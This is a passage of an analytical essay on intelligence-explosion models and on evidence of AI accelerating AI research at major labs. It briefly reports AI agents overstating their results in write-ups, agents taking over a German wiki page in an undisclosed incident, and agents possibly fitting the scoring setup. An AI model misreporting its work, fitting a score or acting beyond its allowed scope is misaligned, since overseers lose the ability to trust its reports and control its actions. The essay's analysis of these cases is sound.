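Von Foerster may never have expected a doomsday. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) reads his paper as tongue-in-cheek, and as an argument that something would act as a thermostat and hold the population within bounds. That seems fair, since the announcement itself includes the "if", even though headlines like the one over Gibbs's article leave it out. Ord makes a related point about models of AI, that a formula ending in infinity can still be a good description until it breaks. Von Foerster's formula worked well for about 35 years after its publication.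 A planner in 1960 could have used it to estimate fairly well how many people would need schools in 1985, but not to prepare for 2026.

### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known attempt to base a singularity on the history of technology. In his account, each advance helps produce the next, which alone would make growth exponential. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially, making growth doubly exponential.

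For evidence, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so he expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The computing figures are measurements, but the 20,000 years are much harder to interpret because nobody has a unit for comparing the invention of the aeroplane with that of email.

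Kurzweil, the writer people most associate with the singularity, doesn't believe in a mathematical singularity, in which growth reaches infinity. According to Ord, Kurzweil suggested the A log A form in 2003 partly because it stays finite, and said it was hard to see how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, has objected that exponential growth is only the first part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and then their numbers level off. The usual equation is

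dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it still grows at 90 percent of that rate. So an S-curve looks like an exponential for a long time, and the early data say very little about where the ceiling is. That cuts both ways. A forecaster can't rule out a ceiling because growth has been smooth so far, and a sceptic can't locate one by pointing out that there must be one somewhere.

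Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that when one approaches its limit, another takes over, so the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Computing had already gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit, but thinks it is more than a century away.

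The record up to 2001 supports him on computing, but it can't support the general law, which he applies to all of technology. Successors don't always appear. Trains, cars, propeller aircraft and jets each raised the speed at which ordinary people could travel, and anyone who drew that curve in 1960 would have seen the same stack of S-curves. But airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and airlines retired Concorde, the one exception, in 2003. Engineers knew how to go faster, but few passengers would pay for it.

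### Quiggin's economic objection

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) makes that unevenness his main point in *The Singularity has been postponed*. Most of the post is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The book took six weeks to reach him by sea from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download shelves of books in minutes. He argues that people who spend their lives at computers think all technology is racing ahead, when outside computing it has "slowed to a crawl". Kurzweil's side tends to answer that slow cars don't matter if people will one day upload their minds and travel at the speed of light, but that assumes the breakthrough that is in dispute.

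Some of Quiggin's argument is dated. For example, he dismissed biotechnology based on its record up to 2005, which is weak evidence about 2026. His argument about money has aged better, and *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) restates it briefly. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the elasticity of demand measures how much more. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same.

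An elasticity slightly above or below 1 makes a large difference when prices fall a long way. Suppose the price of computing falls by a factor of 1,000. With an elasticity of 1.2, people buy about 4,000 times as much and spend four times as much money. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy 250 times as much and spend a quarter as much. Quiggin says elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, he expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others much as they were, and investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In late November 2026 he thought the second outcome looked slightly more likely, but said nobody could tell for sure.

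In Kurzweil's simplified model, computing power grows exponentially if spending on computing is constant. Growth becomes doubly exponential only because he assumes that spending also grows exponentially. If computing keeps a fixed share of the economy, spending can grow only as fast as the economy does, perhaps 3 percent a year, so the growth rate of computing power would still rise, but slowly.

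Quiggin's argument is weaker as a case against an intelligence explosion. Computing power per dollar rose enormously during the same decades in which computing's share of the economy barely moved, so a flat share doesn't mean that capability has stalled. He also concedes that superintelligent agents would break the pattern. He does give a good reason to doubt that fast progress in computing will automatically speed up everything else.

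### The choice of scale

Whether progress counts as exponential can depend on how people choose to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength means the odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every eight years. Its rating rises linearly while its odds rise exponentially. Both are valid measures, but some papers use the ratings to conclude that progress in chess has been merely linear, unlike progress elsewhere.

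General intelligence is harder to measure than chess skill because people don't even agree on what to count. A claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore means little until the speaker says what is doubling, and Gawdat doesn't. A sceptic who finds a scale on which progress looks linear doesn't prove much either.

Growth that reaches infinity is less sensitive to the scale. If A becomes infinite on some date, the logarithm of A becomes infinite on the same date, so switching from odds to ratings can't hide a true singularity or create one. Some other changes of scale can. For example, if engineers measure a machine by the average time between its failures, that average becomes infinite when the error rate falls to zero, even though the machine now simply works every time. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the event horizon.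 Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

Ord applies the warning to one of the most popular measures of AI progress. The research group METR rates AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizon has been growing exponentially, or perhaps faster, and might some day approach infinity. Ord writes that even this would only mean the system never failed at the kind of routine computer work in METR's tests. It might still be uncreative, or slow to learn anything new.

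## The feedback loop of AI improving AI

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when one link in its feedback loop broke. The loop behind an intelligence explosion has two links. More research effort has to produce better AI, and better AI has to add to the research effort. Several groups have modeled the first link by adapting an equation that economists use to study how research drives economic growth.

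Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of the feedback loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate their own research. They focus on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, and assume the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Software allows the fastest loop because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while better chips take years to design and build.

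### Building the model

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it, which one can think of as a number of researchers. In the simplest case, each researcher improves the software by a fixed percentage a year:

dA/dt = A × E

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the progress exactly. People duplicate one another's work, or wait for one another's results. An exponent λ (lambda) on effort allows for this:

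dA/dt = A × E^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more.

Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. A second exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly that happens:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the percentage improvement that the same people can make in a year. A fixed staff therefore slows down. A growing staff can keep up a steady pace if its growth just cancels the rising difficulty, and in that case every doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of software quality. This is the returns ratio:

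r = λ/β

Now let AI supply all the effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β),

where c is another constant. A doubling of A doubles the workforce, and a doubled workforce brings r further doublings of A. If r is below 1, each trip around the loop yields less than the last and progress slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, it is hyperbolic. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different number, though it passes 1 at the same point.)

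The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of words, a day. On research tasks with an eight-hour limit, models have used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that no chips are set aside for customers.

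### Seventeen months to infinity

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates both for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The percentage growth rate of A then rises as A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.

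The calculation also needs a starting speed. Recent estimates suggest that better software halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, which corresponds to growth of 0.154 a month. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out that the formula then reaches infinity after

1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

The table follows the formula toward that date. The clock starts when AI does all the research.

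| Months elapsed | Time left | Pace of progress | Software quality | Time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 months | 1 | 1 | 3.9 months |
| 8.3 | 8.3 months | 2 | 6 | 2 months |
| 15.0 | 7 weeks | 10 | 370 | 12 days |
| 16.5 | 5 days | 100 | 130,000 | 29 hours |
| 16.6 | 12 hours | 1,000 | 49 million | 3 hours |

The first doubling takes 3.9 months because growth speeds up during it. Chan and colleagues use the full 4.5 months, so in their calculation the pace of progress reaches ten times today's after about 17 months and becomes infinite after 19. At the tenfold pace, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

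They don't treat the end of the curve as a date. Even unlimited labour could not deliver unlimited progress, because some problems have to be solved in order and chips can run only so fast. The bottom row, for example, requires software to double in quality every three hours, but a single large training run can take three months or more. The returns ratio must also fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its physical limits. Economists have tested equations like this one mostly against growth of a few percent a year. Von Foerster's population curve went wrong in the same way.

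The third row is much easier to believe. It requires software about 370 times better than at the start, which is 8.5 doublings, or a little over three years of progress at the starting speed. The model can help us judge whether that much progress could fit into 15 months.

The calculation also assumes that the whole AI workforce keeps working to make AI more capable. If a company permanently moved half of it to something else, such as safety research, the formula would reach infinity after about 44 months. Li and colleagues show that diverting a growing share of the workforce can prevent the formula from reaching infinity at all. With the central values, growth becomes only exponential if the company diverts 47 percent by the time AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85 percent by the time it is a thousand times as capable.

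### Adding chips and money

AI could improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They find two channels that can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. One is technological, as when better chips run more AI researchers, who design better chips and software. The other is economic, because AI raises output, which can pay for more research.

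Two feedback loops that would each fade on their own can produce accelerating growth when combined. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. Doubling the AI workforce would then produce 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip power. The size of the workforce depends on the product of the two, so it would double another 1.3 times. Growth would accelerate because each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

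Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result, provided that automation spreads quickly enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research rather than predicting it, so the six years aren't a forecast of when a singularity will happen. The economic feedback, in which growth from AI funds more research, should also start slowly, since AI has to raise output well beyond the computing industry before that growth can pay for much more research than companies already fund.

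Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Software is the fastest loop but, by these estimates, the least likely to keep accelerating, which is a difficulty for anyone expecting a sudden explosion.

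### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement in AI immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, a person or an AI has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that it matters more than anything else for whether growth can reach infinity.

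He starts with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AIs take over the research that keeps this going, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. As in Chalmers's example, the times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

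Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because engineers still have to build and test each new machine. The fourth round and every round after it take three months. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value, with a one-year minimum for comparison.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum | Two years every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
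| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | no value | 537 million | 512 | 32 |

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, growth can't reach infinity in finite time. This holds even if each round is more productive than the last, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time on two conditions. The rounds must shorten so fast that their total length is finite, and the improvements must add up without limit. The second condition is surprisingly easy to meet, since improvements can shrink from round to round, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and still add up without limit.

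Ord therefore warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If every round took three months but each brought a larger jump than the last, the doubling time would shrink toward zero, but the curve would still be finite on every date. Li and colleagues get the same result by adding a fixed delay to the model of Chan and colleagues, so that an improvement adds to the workforce only after deployment. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, A still grows doubly exponentially, with its logarithm doubling about every 6.4 months, but it no longer reaches infinity on a finite date.

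Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some rounds are already short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes an agent good at research, and improving it repeatedly without changing the model should soon stop producing gains. A better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

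Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, have considered AI systems that speed up their own training. A company that finds a way to train ten times as efficiently can train a better model in the usual three months or an equally good one in about nine days. It can also train a finished model further instead of starting from scratch. Faster training runs and further training both shorten the rounds of improvement, but Eth and Davidson don't suggest that such gains could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

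He thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. At first, it is exponential and human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens into an S. That ceiling might be well below perfect intelligence, since the explosion could first run into the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

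An intelligence explosion could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. His argument is strong against the first of the four senses of "singularity", the curve that reaches infinity, but weak against an intelligence explosion, which does not require the curve to reach infinity.

### How good is the evidence for r?

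If the infinity is out of the picture, r still decides whether progress accelerates once AI does the research. The central estimates from Ho and Whitfill range from 1.2 to 1.9 in the three subfields. Their 90 percent intervals are much wider:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three include values below 1, where there would be no explosion.

Li and colleagues show how much this uncertainty affects the dates. Their distribution for r matches the first interval and gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 imply extremely long waits. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, and the interval behind them is unreliable.

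The estimate of r is shaky partly because nobody has measured research effort directly. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. If they defined a subfield too narrowly, they missed people in neighboring areas whose ideas contributed to the progress. Their estimate could then be too high or too low, depending on how fast that missing group was growing.

The estimate of λ is also a reason for caution. In the economic model, λ is normally at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way, but the central estimate is 1.40, which means that doubling the staff would multiply progress by 2.6. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99 and eliminate the explosion, but this probably overcorrects. When effort and quality both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so if the estimate of one is too high, the other may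 be too. Even if the estimate of 1.39 for r is exactly right, lowering λ to 1 means the formula reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 17.

A more serious problem is that companies were rapidly adding chips during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power but fairly small ones without it. Chan and colleagues say this dependence would push estimates of r upward. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and this omission pushes them downward.

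The link from better AI to more research effort, E = kA, may be the weakest premise. It is reasonable if A measures how efficiently a given AI runs, because halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. But the existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training, and more efficient training tends to yield a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is equivalent to. With the central values, the loop accelerates only if each doubling of A adds at least 65 percent to the effective workforce, and E = kA assumes that it adds 100 percent.

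It also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so the paper separates efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

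The objection can support either side. Many mediocre AI researchers might achieve very little, so the millions of workers in the earlier estimate could be far less useful than they sound. But if one brilliant researcher can contribute more than any number of mediocre ones, then improvements in ability add more to research than they do in the model, and the true r is higher. Ord therefore sees models based on efficiency as a lower bound on what might happen, and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

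Ho and Whitfill want experiments to settle some of this, for instance by giving research teams different computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic, because experiments in the next year or two would use AI that can't yet do the whole job. Such AI would run into diminishing returns even if a later system that could do everything would not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, says the returns to research away from steady growth still need to be measured, and an explosion would be very far from steady growth. Even a good measurement would cover only a limited range of A. Ord shows that evidence from such a range can't establish whether the loop will eventually run away, though a value above 1 is some evidence that it will.

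For now, the evidence makes an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not. It comes nowhere near supporting a date.

### Computing, data and slow experiments

If a company multiplies its researchers by a thousand but buys no more chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power as before. AI research consists largely of running experiments, so this could matter a great deal.

Suppose effective effort depends on computing power and labour together, with a weight of two-thirds on computing power:

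effort = computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by only 26 percent. The returns to labour alone then fall to a third, and an r of 1.39 drops to 0.46, which would end the software explosion. If computing and labour are even harder to substitute for each other, effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company adds.

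Better software may also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, depending on how large each experiment has to be. If they can learn what they need from small models, each gain in efficiency lets them run more tests. But if a useful experiment has to use, say, 1 percent of the computing that goes into the largest training run, a company with enough computing for one of those runs can do only a hundred experiments instead, however good its algorithms get.

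Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions, but a method that works at a small scale may fail at a large one. Both sides need information that only AI companies have, such as how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers.

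Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, because software can often test whether a change improved a model. It works much less well in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion could therefore make AI far more capable in some fields than in others.

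Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up research. If a tenth of the work in a project still takes as long as before, and the rest has to wait for it, making everything else instantaneous speeds the project up only tenfold. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues show that this could happen quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do.

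Such a limit could still allow a dangerous burst of progress. Progress would stop accelerating at some multiple of today's speed, and a tenfold speedup would already meet most definitions of an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case against the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim requires growth to accelerate for an implausibly long time, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, that physical resources are limited, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

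Economists have studied the objection about ideas the most. Thorstad points to research on Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. By 2014, keeping it going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This shows that ideas were getting harder to find, which in the model means that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and at one doubling every two years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives an r of about 5.

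Eth and Davidson likewise answer this objection by treating the returns to software research as something to estimate. If those returns are large enough, progress can accelerate even though each new idea is harder to find than the last. Chips are a generous example, because research effort there includes money for equipment as well as people, whereas a software explosion would have to rely on extra labour alone, which lowers r. More transistors also don't translate directly into better AI research.

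Thorstad's point about performance is harder to assess because, as with chess ratings, it depends on the scale used to measure it. The model requires better software to do the work of more researchers, and the 65 percent threshold sets how much more. It doesn't require intelligence to grow in proportion to anything. But if Thorstad is right that gains in performance lag far behind gains in computing, AI could fall short of that threshold, and the loop would slow down even with r at 1.39.

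He is right about physical limits, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but they disagree with him about whether that will happen soon enough to matter. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to those limits, the returns to research, and the initial jump in speed from automation. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that an explosion would pack more than three years of current AI progress into one year.

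A burst like that would be far more modest than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, which is that growth would keep accelerating until AI surpassed people by orders of magnitude. His demand for strong evidence is most convincing against that hypothesis, since each extra doubling adds another chance of hitting a bottleneck. It is less convincing against eight or nine fast doublings, because AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency every few months with people doing much of the work.

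## How far AI already speeds up AI research

The model of a software explosion begins when AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, so judging how close an explosion is requires knowing how much of the work AI does today and whether it has changed the pace of research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes observers who disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. Some see full automation approaching, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

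People disagree about how far AI speeds up AI research partly because they conflate four things: writing a project's code, running its experiments, choosing what to research, and raising the pace at which AI improves. AI can do any of the first three without necessarily raising that pace. If coding takes up 40 percent of a research project and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

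Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell the systems they are measuring.

### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines but not their quality.

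A survey comes a little closer to measuring useful output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

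AI also does work that nobody would have done otherwise, which makes it hard to measure how much labour it saves. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no manager would have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes made some of Anthropic's software more reliable without saving four years of labour.

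OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its agents run. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still adds to the total. As Li and colleagues point out, numbers like this describe how a laboratory operates and don't estimate how much research labour the agents are worth, which is the quantity used in the model of the feedback loop.

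Agent use is also very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and someone at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who manage projects.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much people are still involved, because it can approach 100 percent while people remain involved in nearly all of the code. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in the autumn of 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

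People also have to check the code. Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude inspect every proposed change as well. In a test on past mistakes, the company found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Scientists in other fields describe a similar shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 of them, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, along with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a large demand for checking AI output.

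### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

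The test shows that, within a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person does in half a day to doing far better, on a job with a fixed goal and success that a computer can measure. It doesn't show that Anthropic can now train its large models 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and experts have presumably already removed much of the inefficiency from code that a company pays to run.

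AI has also become much better at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly over that period, so some of the increase would probably have happened without help from AI. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself chose the goal, the deadline and the measurements.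 By its own data, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence is that its researchers now ask their colleagues for less help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. The decline in attendance is harder to dismiss than a survey because the office hours weren't set up to measure AI.

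OpenAI has commercial reasons to publicise these figures. It reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a later post about how better models expand what customers can afford to do. It also had reason to appear transparent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released the research figures just after evidence emerged that it had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

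In its most ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave agents a whole research project, which was roughly to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored answers by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. They designed every experiment themselves and used about $18,000 of computing.

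Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. More importantly, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have found something that works mainly in the setting where they were scored, and a company would still need someone to notice that before using the result.

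### Choosing what to research

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can decide what to try next. Researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions from January to March 2026 when the person had taken a detour. They showed various models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

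Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, so beating the person should have been fairly easy. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Neither figure shows who is better overall, because that depends on how often researchers ordinarily go wrong. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence of progress, since both models faced the same moments.

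At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's statement that people still do the planning, because a decision as short as "Stop this project" can matter more than a month of code.

Three outside tests go further. In *TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The efficiency of AI on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts around the middle of 2026.

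AI did much worse when the research group Epoch AI asked it to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. AI agents that had never seen the paper introducing the technique had to find a new method that improved a model as much. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best effort, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 managed 2 percent. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

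In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers reviewed the two results and rejected both.

These findings are more consistent than they seem, because the tests covered different amounts of the research process. In *TasteVal*, the task was already set and another system handled the code, so the model only had to choose informative experiments and interpret them, an important part of research but not all of it. Epoch AI's agents also had to come up with the idea and carry it out. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the work had to satisfy the people who knew the question best, which required noticing flaws that no score would reveal.

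The comparisons also differed in whom AI was measured against. Recruited experts had only just been given their task. A published technique is one of the ideas that worked, out of everything that many researchers tried, and hardly any of them could invent another as good on demand. So the 15 percent doesn't show that AI is worse than a typical researcher at inventing methods. A system could easily use its experiments more efficiently than most experts and still fail to match the best idea of the year.

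The tests also used different models. Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5, and a few months matter a lot for a skill that doubles every three months. But age can't explain everything. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human technique. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Anthropic argues that the missing judgment matters less than some people think, because great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only had to set the direction, each of them could steer far more work than before. That is plausible for much of the daily work. But in Epoch AI's test, the agents got less than a sixth of the way to matching a good training method from one recent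 paper, which is the kind of step that fills the years between breakthroughs.

Anthropic has reasons to want its argument accepted. It sells Claude, and it wants developers and governments to build the means for a coordinated slowdown, which seems more urgent if AI is about to take over its own development. To its credit, Anthropic itself supplied the caveats that most weaken its numbers, including the check with the 127 strong moments.

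### Proofs that a computer can check

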